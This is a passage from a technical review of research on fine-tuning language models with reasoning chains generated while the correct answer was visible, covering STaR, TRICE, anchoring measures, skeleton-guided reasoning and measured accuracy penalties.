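Phan and colleagues argue that STaR neglects hard problems. TRICE follows the gradient of log μ, where μ is the success rate. STaR approximately follows that gradient multiplied by μ, as filtered fine-tuning does, so it gives less weight to problems the model rarely solves. The rescue step should make up for this, but it works only when it produces a chain that passes the filter, and otherwise the problem drops out of training.

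They also found that a model trained with STaR memorizes its chains, because STaR takes many training steps on one fixed set. On every BIG-Bench Hard task, the final training loss for a whole chain was below 0.06, which corresponds to reproducing the chain word for word about 94% of the time. The next round then starts with much the same chains, so the model learns little new from it.

Their experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They tuned a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and adapted STaR to work the same way. The table shows test accuracy when the model always takes the most probable next token. Rejection sampling here means drawing four chains per question without showing the model the answer, then training on the correct ones.

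| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on answers without reasoning | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, correct chains only | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, also using failed attempts | 72.8% | 74.7% |

By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct chain for 98.8% of training questions on both benchmarks. STaR had found one for 91.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and 80.2% on GSM8K, which supports the claim that STaR stops learning from hard problems. BIG-Bench Hard has only about 150 training questions per task, so memorization probably hurt STaR more there than it would on a larger dataset.

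TRICE clearly beat STaR, but these results are little evidence that showing the model the answer helps. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues filled the memory with chains generated without the answer, because including it led to slower training and worse results. The best method on that benchmark was rejection sampling, which never shows the model the answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE used the answer prefix and beat rejection sampling, but TRICE also has a memory, which rejection sampling lacks. Phan and colleagues report no run on those tasks with a memory filled without the answer, so it is unclear how much the prefix contributed.

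### Training a model to answer first and explain afterwards

STaR and TRICE both train the model to reason before it answers. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead trained two small models, GPT2-Large and T5-Large, to answer before reasoning, using reasoning written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Small models often make mistakes in their reasoning, and answering first keeps those mistakes from affecting the answer.

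This text looks like answer-prefix conditioning, but the small student model isn't given an answer. It has to generate one right after the question, as in the earlier case where the trainer keeps the answer tokens and trains on them. Only the teacher's prompt included the correct answer, with an instruction to think step by step about why it was right. The teacher's reasoning was therefore conditioned on the answer, whether the student learned to write the answer before or after the reasoning.

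Answering first did better than reasoning first on nine of the twelve tasks with each model and tied on one. On CommonsenseQA, GPT2-Large scored 56.4% when it answered first and 35.0% when it reasoned first. On GSM8K, reasoning first was slightly better, at 7.0% against 6.6%, though both scores are very low.

A student trained on answers with no reasoning is a more useful comparison. GPT2-Large trained this way scored 52.7% on CommonsenseQA, so most of the 21-point gap came from the small model doing badly when it had to reason first. Adding explanations to the answers raised the score by less than 4 points. With T5-Large, explanations added about 1 point on CommonsenseQA, and on four other tasks the answer-first student did worse than the one trained on answers alone.

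The model explains its answer only after giving it, so any benefit from the explanation has to come through training. Chen, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the explanation makes the model focus on hard examples. In their account, when the model answers wrongly, it goes on to justify the wrong answer, which moves it further from the teacher's text and raises the loss. They did observe a higher loss on those examples. But their training formula computes the loss on the explanation with the correct answer in the context, not the model's wrong one, so their account of the cause is doubtful.

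Putting the answer first saves time because the software can stop once it has the answer, which made answering at least 50 times faster in tests. This suits simple questions, and a follow-up model chooses for each question whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. Reasoning models have since done the opposite, writing long think blocks before they answer.

### What later work kept

Later work kept STaR's loop of sampling chains and fine-tuning on those with correct answers. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh et al., 2025) describes a stage of this kind in the training of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Many successors dropped the rescue step and sampled more chains per problem instead.

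Sampling more chains per problem can partly achieve the same effect. If a trainer draws M chains for a problem and averages the gradient over the correct ones, the problem's weight relative to the ideal gradient of log μ is 1 − (1 − μ)^M, where μ is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, the weight is 0.01 with one chain and 0.47 with 64. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) similarly finds that the simplest form of reinforcement learning maximizes the success rate, while rejection sampling maximizes something close to its logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm itself as its objective, as TRICE did.

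Researchers have disagreed about whether rescue or random sampling produces worse reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tried more random sampling instead of rescue and found that it produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and worse models. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) reports that rescue substantially increased the number of such solutions in preliminary experiments, and uses random sampling instead. The strength of the model may explain the disagreement. Phan and colleagues, who also sampled randomly, suggest that their model was more likely than GPT-J to write good chains from the start.

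Koh and colleagues turned the rescue step off for mathematics because it "meaningfully degrades performance", but kept it for other subjects. They also tested a change to STaR, which restarts from the original model each round. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 79.0%. Much of that increase came from one causal-reasoning benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. On the other five benchmarks in their main results, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.8 points.

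Some recent pipelines still use rescue for problems a model can't solve. *SkillFactory* (2025) puts the answer in the prompt for questions that are too hard for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tells the model never to mention it. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), Khanna, Nandan and colleagues also put the answer in the prompt when training a model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. Zelikman and colleagues warned about two-way decisions like this one, and a second model had to screen out chains that did not read like independent analysis.

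In that project, STaR-style training raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 81.7%, and the two together reached 82.6%. The combination helped more with confident detection of malicious alerts, raising recall from 44.8% with reinforcement learning alone to 53.0%. Khanna and colleagues did not test the loop without rescue, so the gain may come from the chains the model wrote unaided.

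STaR with rescue is also still a baseline for newer methods, including *EpiCaR* (2026), which describes it as improving accuracy but making calibration much worse. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

Filtering out chains with wrong answers may not improve training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected chains scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, while one trained on only the 421 with correct answers scored 43.3%. The filter had removed many of the long, exploratory chains on difficult problems. But the difference is two problems out of thirty, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so the extra data could explain it.

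## Inspecting the reasoning for traces of the supplied answer

A correctness filter checks only the final answer. To find out whether the reasoning supports that answer, someone has to read the chains or score them in another way. Zelikman and colleagues read theirs and identified six kinds of bad argument behind correct answers. Peng and colleagues built numerical measures of how strongly a supplied answer shapes a chain, then used them to compare two ways of weakening that influence.

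### Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer

Zelikman and colleagues faulted some of GPT-J's CommonsenseQA chains for asserting that the chosen option has the required property. When the question was what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something a person would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer was therefore "increased knowledge".

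Both premises are true, but the first repeats the question and the second only asserts that this option fits. Two of the other options, "see things differently" and "appreciation of nature", also fit, and changing a few words would make the argument support either one equally well. The argument therefore can't be what led the model to the right option.

Sometimes the model even put the answer into its restatement of the question. One question asked what small thing a singer had when he caught his foot on a wire. The model began by writing that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, then concluded "stumble". In other chains, it gave no argument, or stated as fact something the question left open, such as that a bottle was broken. In another, it explained why a small dog would bark up a tree by noting that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but irrelevant.

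The sixth fault appeared only when some of the supplied answers stayed in the training text. In one question, Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the options included "airport" and "train station". The model generated reasoning that people wait for flights at airports, but then gave the recorded answer, "train station".

Only that last fault clearly comes from seeing the answer. The handwritten examples in the prompt were already circular in the same way as the science chain. One of them reasons that the right option has to be somewhere crowded, that populated areas are crowded by definition, and that "populated areas" is therefore correct. A model imitating those examples would write circular arguments whether or not it saw the answer.

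A survey of 20 crowdworkers gives some evidence of this. It used explanations from a model trained without the rescue step, so none of the model's training chains came from a supplied answer. One of these explanations was that people who go to court are likely to have hurt feelings, so the result of civil action is going to court. Yet the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to ones that people had written. Many of the human explanations were careless, and Zelikman and colleagues don't treat the result as a sign of human-level reasoning. The result does suggest that an auditor should not rely on whether a chain reads well.

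### Three measures of the answer's influence

Peng and colleagues study open-ended questions that people ask chatbots, where a good answer may take several paragraphs. Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, wrote a reference answer to each question and improved it over several rounds. Smaller Qwen models then wrote reasoning toward that answer, a process the researchers call reverse chain-of-thought generation. Their basic prompt asks for a "Solution" section followed by an "Explanation" section. This suggests that the model's own response began with the answer, which would make the set-up closer to answer-prefix conditioning than most.

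**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's wording that reappears in the chain. If c is the chain and a is the answer, it is

A_lex = LCS(c, a) / |a|

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Suppose the question is why bread goes stale, and the answer is "starch recrystallizes as bread cools". A chain containing "so the starch probably recrystallizes" shares two of the five words, for a score of 0.4. A chain saying that long sugar molecules lock back into ordered crystals once the loaf leaves the oven scores 0, although it gives away just as much.

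**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much more certain the model is about its next token when it can see the answer. The uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 2 bits if four are equally likely. At each of several points sampled along the chain, the comparison is

H(next token | x, chain so far) − H(next token | x, a, chain so far)

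where x is the question. In outline, the score is the average of these gaps. After "Bread goes stale mainly because of", a model without the answer might give four words an equal chance, while one that can see the answer is certain of "starch". The gap there is 2 bits. At a point where grammar allows only one word, both versions are certain and the gap is zero.

**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how far the finished chain makes the answer predictable. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per answer token, so that ℓ(a | x) = log₂ P(a | x) / |a|. Then

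A_prob = [ℓ(a | x, c) − ℓ(a | x)] / [−ℓ(a | x)]

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If each token of the bread answer costs 2 bits on average given only the question, and 1.5 bits after the chain, the chain has removed a quarter of the surprise and A_prob is 0.25. The real values are much lower. Under the basic prompt, chains from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 removed about 6% of the surprise on average, presumably because most of what is unpredictable in a long answer is its exact wording.

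Plotting trajectory anchoring against probabilistic anchoring gives four zones.

| Zone | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Low | Low | The chain resembles ordinary answer-blind reasoning |
| Encode | Low | High | The chain develops normally but contains the answer |
| Monitor | High | Low | The answer steers the chain without appearing in it |
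| Copy | High | High | The chain is close to a restatement of the answer |

In their February 2026 preprint, Peng and colleagues built artificial chains to locate the zones. An ordinary answer-blind chain marks the Reason corner, and the answer itself, used as a chain, marks Copy. An answer-blind chain with the answer appended marks Encode. The answer reduced to its function words, such as "the" and "of", marks the remaining corner.

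The corners are less distinct than you would expect from their names. For Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring was scaled so that an answer-blind chain scores 0 and the bare answer scores 100. The chain built to mark Encode should have scored low, but it scored 70. So the difference between Encode and Copy depends partly on where the boundary is drawn.

### Telling the model not to reveal the answer

The obvious remedy is to forbid the model to mention the answer, as some of the pipelines described earlier do. Peng and colleagues tested a prompt containing three instructions not to output or hint at anything from the solution. A harsher version adds an instruction to show no sign of having seen the solution, with a threat of severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

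In the preprint, lexical anchoring (word overlap) for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 fell from 48.5 with the neutral prompt to 45.3 with the prohibition and 42.9 with the threat, but trajectory anchoring rose by about a tenth. The table gives the final version's figures for the same model. The KL column is another measure of how much seeing the answer changes the next-token probabilities, and the last column is the raw gain in the answer's log-probability.

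| Prompt | Trajectory anchoring (× 100) | KL divergence | Bits gained per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.5 | 0.961 | 0.141 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 34.7 | 0.998 | 0.135 |
| Told not to, with a threat | 34.7 | 0.990 | 0.133 |
| QA-SUP, another suppression variant | 30.4 | 0.876 | 0.193 |
| PG-SUP, another suppression variant | 29.9 | 0.838 | 0.216 |
| Skeleton first | 22.8 | 0.648 | 0.111 |

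In the first three rows, the two columns other than the one for leaked words suggest that the answer influenced the reasoning slightly more after the prohibition than before it. An auditor who searched only for leaked words would instead conclude that the prohibition had improved the data.

That warning is useful, but the effect is small and doesn't hold for suppression in general. Two of the four suppression variants lowered trajectory anchoring, though their chains made the answer more predictable. On Qwen3-8B, the prohibition hardly moved chains between zones. The share in the Monitor zone, where chains should go according to the theory, was 26.3% with the neutral prompt, 26.6% with the prohibition and 26.8% with the threat.

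The claim has also changed between versions. The preprint used a different middle measure, entropic anchoring, which combined how flat the entropy was over the whole chain with how erratically it jumped from step to step. It reported that suppression raised both entropic and probabilistic anchoring, but on Qwen3-8B entropic anchoring fell from 52.5 to 50.8 with the prohibition. The final version replaced the measure, and its figures show suppression slightly lowering the predictability of the answer under the two main prompts. The conference abstract by Peng and colleagues still includes the earlier finding that suppression increases both kinds of anchoring.

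The public code for these measures, *SSR*, includes example chains and can score other chains in the same format. Its instructions still list entropic anchoring and use the old name, "Cloze", for the Monitor zone, so an auditor should check which definition a score is based on before comparing it with the published numbers.

### Does the model keep watch for the forbidden answer?

Peng and colleagues explain the rise with psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory. People told not to think of a white bear often think of it more, because part of the mind has to keep checking for the bear. On this account, a model told not to reveal an answer has to keep representing it to avoid it, and the answer then influences every step.

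Peng and colleagues present this as a hypothesis with three predictions, and leave testing them to future work. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prohibition should make the model attend more to the answer while it reasons. The answer should also be easier to detect in the model's middle layers, and altering the internal activity related to it should change the output more.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, ran something close to the first two tests, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a task such as describing an arctic environment, and told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or left the bear out of the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the model's internal activity. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than an absent one, but generally harder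 than one the model had been told to include. Average attention to the concept was also slightly lower when it was forbidden, although some attention heads (parallel units that direct attention) in the middle layers showed the reverse.

Testing the monitoring hypothesis requires comparing the effects of forbidding an answer and merely showing it. On that comparison, these results mostly count against the hypothesis. They are not decisive, because telling a model to write about a bear differs from leaving an answer in its context without comment, and a single topic is simpler than a several-paragraph answer.

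*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Models became more likely to output something after being told not to mention it, and a small set of middle-layer heads amplified the forbidden word when the context also contained distracting material. But this rebound was in the forbidden word itself, whereas the answer's words became less common in the chains of Peng and colleagues.

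The two suppression prompts differ from the neutral prompt in more than the prohibition. The neutral prompt asks for reasoning "from the question to your solutions" and for "logical connections" at each step, and the suppression prompts lack both phrases. Lee and colleagues found that small changes of wording can matter a great deal when the answer is in the prompt, so some of the difference in results may come from the missing phrases.

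Another possibility is that the measure rises whenever a chain delays stating its conclusion, even if no monitoring takes place. Suppose half the bread chain is written. If it has already mentioned starch, a model continuing it will predict more about starch with or without the answer, so the entropy gap is small. If the prompt banned any mention of starch, the model still needs the answer to predict what comes next, so the gap is larger.

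Some of the figures fit this explanation, since QA-SUP and PG-SUP produced chains that reveal more about the answer and have smaller gaps. But it can't be complete, because a baseline that blocks repeated word sequences lowered both trajectory anchoring (to 26.6) and the information about the answer (to 0.094 bits per token). The data show that two particular prompts removed words without removing the answer's influence, but they don't establish why.

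### Writing an abstract plan before the reasoning

Peng and colleagues propose an alternative called structural skeleton-guided reasoning, or SSR. The model first writes a skeleton, a numbered list of steps that describe operations without their results. A step can be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning, one paragraph per step. It can see the answer during both stages.

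Each step has one of eight labels: plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarize, backtrack, reflect or branch. For the bread question, a skeleton might be:

1. Plan: separate the possible causes of staling.
2. Retrieve: recall what changes in a loaf after baking.
3. Evaluate: check whether drying alone explains the change.
4. Infer: connect the remaining change to texture.
5. Summarize: state the main cause.

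The final prompt specifies 6 to 12 steps, with at least half marked as needing more detail. For harder tasks, it also calls for some sign of real difficulty, such as comparing approaches or running a check that might fail.

The case for SSR has a mathematical part, based on mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Write I(a; c | x) for what the chain reveals about the answer beyond the question, and S for the skeleton. Then

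I(a; c | x) ≤ I(a; S | x) + I(a; c | x, S)

The first term on the right is what the skeleton reveals, and the second is what the finished reasoning adds. Each label can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the labels in an n-step skeleton contribute at most 3n bits to the first term, or 30 bits for ten steps. The first term also includes whatever the short descriptions leak.

Thirty bits is little compared with a long conversational answer, but an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only about 10 bits to specify. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a skeleton whose labels alone encode the answer to such a problem, though this is unlikely. If the skeleton's length can vary, the length can also carry a few bits. The second term has no useful bound, because the model still sees the answer when it writes the reasoning. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the overall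 reduction as something that must be measured.

With the skeleton, trajectory anchoring in Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 fell from 31.5 to 22.8, and the gain in the answer's log-probability fell from 0.141 to 0.111 bits per token. In Qwen3-8B, the share of chains in the Reason zone rose from 37.6% to 50.6%, with most of the increase coming from Encode and Copy. The share in Monitor fell only from 26.3% to 25.3%, which is odd if the skeleton works by relieving the model of the need to monitor.

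The SSR prompt also forbids the model to reuse the answer's surface wording in the skeleton, and the earlier version forbade any intermediate result or final answer there. The experiment therefore compares a bare prohibition with a long, detailed prompt that combines some prohibitions with a plan, so it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of giving the model something else to aim at.

To test how much the answer still influences the chain, the researchers kept each question, replaced the visible answer with another and generated the chain again. On a measure of changed wording that runs from 0 to 1, neutral chains changed by 0.812 and SSR chains by 0.799. For content words alone, the figures were 0.903 and 0.856. Some of this change would occur between any two samples, but SSR chains evidently still depend heavily on the visible answer.

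### What students learned from these chains

Peng and colleagues tested whether the chains make better training data. They took 100,000 chatbot questions with answers from Qwen3-Max, had Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 write the reasoning under each prompt, and trained several smaller models on the results.

They also tested a distilled version, SSR-D, because models given only the prompt often skipped labels or leaked results into the skeleton. Qwen3-Max first wrote reasoning for a set of questions and answers. Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 split that reasoning into steps, labelled them and summarized each one without its result. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 on these examples with the loss

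−log p(S | x, a) − log p(c | x, a, S)

The first term trains the teacher to write the skeleton from the question and answer, and the second trains it to write the reasoning from the question, answer and skeleton. This specialized teacher then generated 100,000 new reasoning chains for the students.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. In ArenaHard, a model judge compares answers to difficult user requests. MultiChallenge tests models in long conversations, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

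| Chains used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told not to, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

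Suppression helped the students a little on ArenaHard but hurt them on MultiChallenge, by as much as 5.2 points. SSR beat both suppression and the neutral prompt on every test in the table, and SSR-D did better still. The advantage was smaller for a larger student. SSR-D beat the neutral prompt on ArenaHard by 8.7 points with Qwen3-8B and by 3.8 with Qwen3-32B.

Every kind of training badly hurt performance on competition mathematics (last column), which is the result that should most worry a practitioner. Even the best student kept less than two thirds of the original model's score. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the training questions, which contain little mathematics of that kind. That is plausible, but none of these students trained on answer-blind chains for the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the questions and how much from showing the answer.

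It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from weaker anchoring. SSR prompts call for comparisons, caveats and checks, which could improve the training text for other reasons, and SSR-D adds a teacher trained on reasoning from a stronger model. An ablation on Qwen3-8B at least shows that the order of writing matters. When the teacher wrote each skeleton step together with its reasoning, instead of writing the whole skeleton first, the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2. The score was 55.8 without the labels and 53.4 without the short descriptions.

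Another variant forced the output into fixed fields, which software then turned into ordinary text. Word overlap fell but both other measures got worse, so choosing by lexical anchoring alone would again have led to the wrong version. More than half of the paragraphs were a single sentence, compared with about 2% for normal SSR.

### A good derivation also makes its answer predictable

In mathematics, probabilistic anchoring can't distinguish a correct derivation from a bare statement of the answer. The chain "Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are 72, and 480 − 72 =" makes 408 almost certain, as a correct derivation should. If the model could not already work out the product from the question, this chain scores close to 1, and so does a chain consisting only of "The answer is 408".

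The penalized objective and Chen and colleagues' leak filter, both described earlier, favour chains that make the answer more predictable, which is a fault under this measure. The approaches differ because the types of question differ. A mathematics problem has one answer, which the reasoning should determine, but a request for advice has many good answers, so reasoning that predicts the exact wording of one of them was probably derived from it.

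A low anchoring score doesn't necessarily mean a chain is good training data either. Some chains are poor training data because they make the supplied answer less likely than it was given the question alone, yet the formula sets their scores to 0, the best possible score. These made up 4.9% of chains under the neutral prompt and 7.1% under the prohibition, compared with 3.7% for SSR.

Trajectory anchoring has a different limitation, because entropy measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, regardless of which word they favor. In the renewable energy example from Lin and colleagues, suppose supplying the answer changed the probabilities of "hydroelectric" and "geothermal" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy would stay the same, so the gap would be zero even though the answer reversed the model's choice. The KL divergence would reflect the change, which is a good reason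 to report both.

A large gap can also mark the most useful step in a chain. If seeing the answer leads the model to a valid idea that it would hardly ever have had alone, the next token becomes far more predictable with the answer than without it. The measure counts this step as anchoring, even though it is the kind of step the trainer hoped for.

None of the three measures checks whether each step follows from the one before. Peng and colleagues did have a model judge the chains, but only on whether each one addressed the same request as the reference answer and took a compatible position. It approved about 99% of chains under every prompt it assessed, and the circular argument about learning science would easily pass.

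The scores are more informative when compared with a baseline. For a mathematics dataset, the natural baseline is a set of answer-blind chains that solved the same problems. If the answer is just as predictable by the end of those chains, a high final score isn't evidence of copying, and the more useful measures are how early the answer appears or how much of the chain is needed to predict it. But the model has few or no successful answer-blind chains for the problems that a trainer most wants to rescue. For those problems, an auditor can still supply a wrong answer as a control, as suggested earlier.

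## Measuring the cost of fine-tuning on answer-conditioned reasoning

Peng and colleagues did not compare their students with students trained on answer-blind chains for the same questions. Lee and colleagues made this comparison in July 2026, keeping the problems, model and training settings fixed and changing only the prompt that produced the training chains. Every chain ended in the correct answer, yet the student trained on answer-conditioned chains was far worse at mathematics and code.

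### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for mathematics problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem and asked for a solution, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The second prompt thus supplied the answer in the user's turn, not in the response. The model wrote two chains per problem under each prompt. After removing chains with wrong answers, the researchers had 935 problems with a correct chain from each prompt, and they used one of each kind per problem.

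They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on each set of chains, with only the question as input. Training was brief, with one pass over 935 examples in batches of 48, or about 20 weight updates. The table shows scores averaged over three training runs. The penalty is the answer-blind student's score minus the other student's, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Test | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains | Penalty |
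|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice, general knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
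| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice, science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

The programming rows come from a separate pair of students, trained on chains for 379 programming problems. For these problems, the supplied "answer" was a complete reference solution, and a chain counted as correct if its code passed the tests.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Answer-blind training left that score unchanged, so essentially the whole gap between the two students comes from answer-conditioned training making the model worse. In one run on the 500 problems, the answer-blind student solved 86 that the answer-conditioned student missed, and the answer-conditioned student solved 8 that the answer-blind student missed. The gap was zero on the easiest of the test's five levels, about 14 or 15 points on the next two, and about 20 on the hardest two.

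Lee and colleagues explain the multiple-choice results by saying that picking an option takes little derivation. That is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often require it. Their Qwen3-8B also scored only 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond before fine-tuning, while Peng and colleagues report 58.1 for the same model. If the model was not using its full reasoning ability in this test, damage to that ability could easily go undetected.

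The choice of problems is a more important limit. Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 without help, which makes the comparison fair, but trainers usually supply answers for problems the model can't solve.

### How early the answer appears

To find out what was wrong with the chains, Lee and colleagues measured where each one first states the correct answer. Let pos(c) be that point as a fraction of the think block's length. The answer-first rate of a set of chains is the share with pos(c) below 0.2. A chain with a 20,000-character think block is answer-first if the answer appears within the first 4,000 characters.

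The answer was stated early in 26.6% of the answer-blind chains and 47.4% of the answer-conditioned ones. It was stated within the first twentieth of the reasoning in 13.3% of the answer-blind chains and 41.9% of the answer-conditioned ones.

The model had not seen the answer when it wrote the answer-blind chains, but 26.6% of them were answer-first. Some of these probably contain a correct early guess, and in others an answer such as 2 may appear by coincidence. The rate also depends heavily on the problem. For problems whose answer-conditioned chain was answer-first, 48.9% of the answer-blind chains were answer-first too, compared with 6.0% for the other problems. An auditor should therefore compare rates only between chains for the same problems.

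The students' own test outputs, written with no answer shown, had the same tendency to announce answers early. It persisted on the 387 problems that both students and the untrained model solved, where the rate was 45.2% after answer-conditioned training and 35.8% after answer-blind training. But the answer-conditioned student also wrote longer chains, so a fifth of its reasoning covers more text. When Lee and colleagues counted answers within a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The student may have learned to announce answers early, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that its accuracy fell.

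### Wrong answers and answers that never come

The damaged student gave more wrong answers and left more problems unfinished. On MATH-500 problems where both students gave a final answer, it scored 9.5 points lower, a gap Lee and colleagues call the derivation deficit. It also gave no answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student, which they call the termination deficit. The total gap in that run was 15.6 points, so wrong answers account for a little over half of it and unfinished responses for the rest. Both deficits were larger in Qwen3-4B, at 21.1 points for wrong answers and 12.6% of problems unfinished.

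The answer-conditioned training chains were shorter than the others, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700, because a model that knows the answer explores less. But the student trained on them wrote longer chains than the other student at test time, averaging about 17,900 characters against 13,900. Lee and colleagues say that it writes at length without converging because it never learned to derive an unknown answer. Since Qwen3-8B could already derive unknown answers before the 20 updates, it would be more accurate to say that the training disrupted this ability.

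Short training chains alone could have caused the damage. To check, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained another student. It scored 95.0, almost the same as with the full chains. The cuts did no measurable harm, even though many of the shortened chains must break off in the middle of an argument and jump to the answer. Training on complete reasoning written toward a known answer did great harm. Similar controls gave similar results for code and for chains from a different teacher model.

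The control doesn't rule out the possibility that a lack of false starts and second thoughts could matter more than a chain's length. Answer-conditioned chains may contain few of either, whereas a chain that is cut short keeps those that came before the cut.

### The penalty across eight models

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more models, each trained on its own chains. The last column shows how much supplying the answer raised the answer-first rate of the training chains. All scores are for MATH-500.

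| Model | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty | Rise in answer-first rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
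| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The answer-conditioned student always scored lower than the answer-blind one, but it sometimes improved on its own starting point. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, rose from 79.6 to 82.4. Someone who trained only on answer-conditioned chains would probably have called this a success, without learning that answer-blind chains would have raised the score by ten points. The tiny penalty in the last row is also misleading, because both kinds of training lowered that model's score by at least 12 points.

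The last two columns have a correlation of 0.96, so the trainer can run a screening test before training anything by measuring the change in the answer-first rate on a small sample of chains. Lee and colleagues predicted the penalties of four models this way before evaluating the trained students. They predicted 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and found 17.6. The largest error was for Qwen3-1.7B, where they predicted 24.4 and found 29.8. All four predictions were too low.

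The sample has only eight models, and six of the rows come from single training runs, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.79. The largest penalties also fell on models that started above 90, whose scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Lee and colleagues found that the correlation was still 0.91 after they controlled for the starting score. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, where supplying the answer raised the answer-first rate by 45.5 points. Both of its students fell below 5% accuracy, so the results don't support using the screening test for changes that large.

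The harm also occurs when a model trains on another model's chains. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower with answer-conditioned chains from Llama-Nemotron-8B than with answer-blind ones, and 10.2 points lower with chains from GLM-Z1-9B. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on Qwen3-8B's chains, the penalty varied widely across three runs, at 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

### Changing the instruction or editing the chains

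Lee and colleagues separated two interventions, showing the answer and asking for reasoning that reaches it, by leaving the answer in the prompt and changing the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer in the prompt | MATH-500 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive-first: solve from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
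| Final-check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Judging by their names, one of the last two wordings offers the answer for checking a finished result, and the other keeps it apart from the task. The derive-first instruction removed nearly three quarters of the penalty, and its chains had an answer-first rate of 36.0%, about halfway between those of the two original sets. Most of the harm in this experiment therefore came from asking for a justification.

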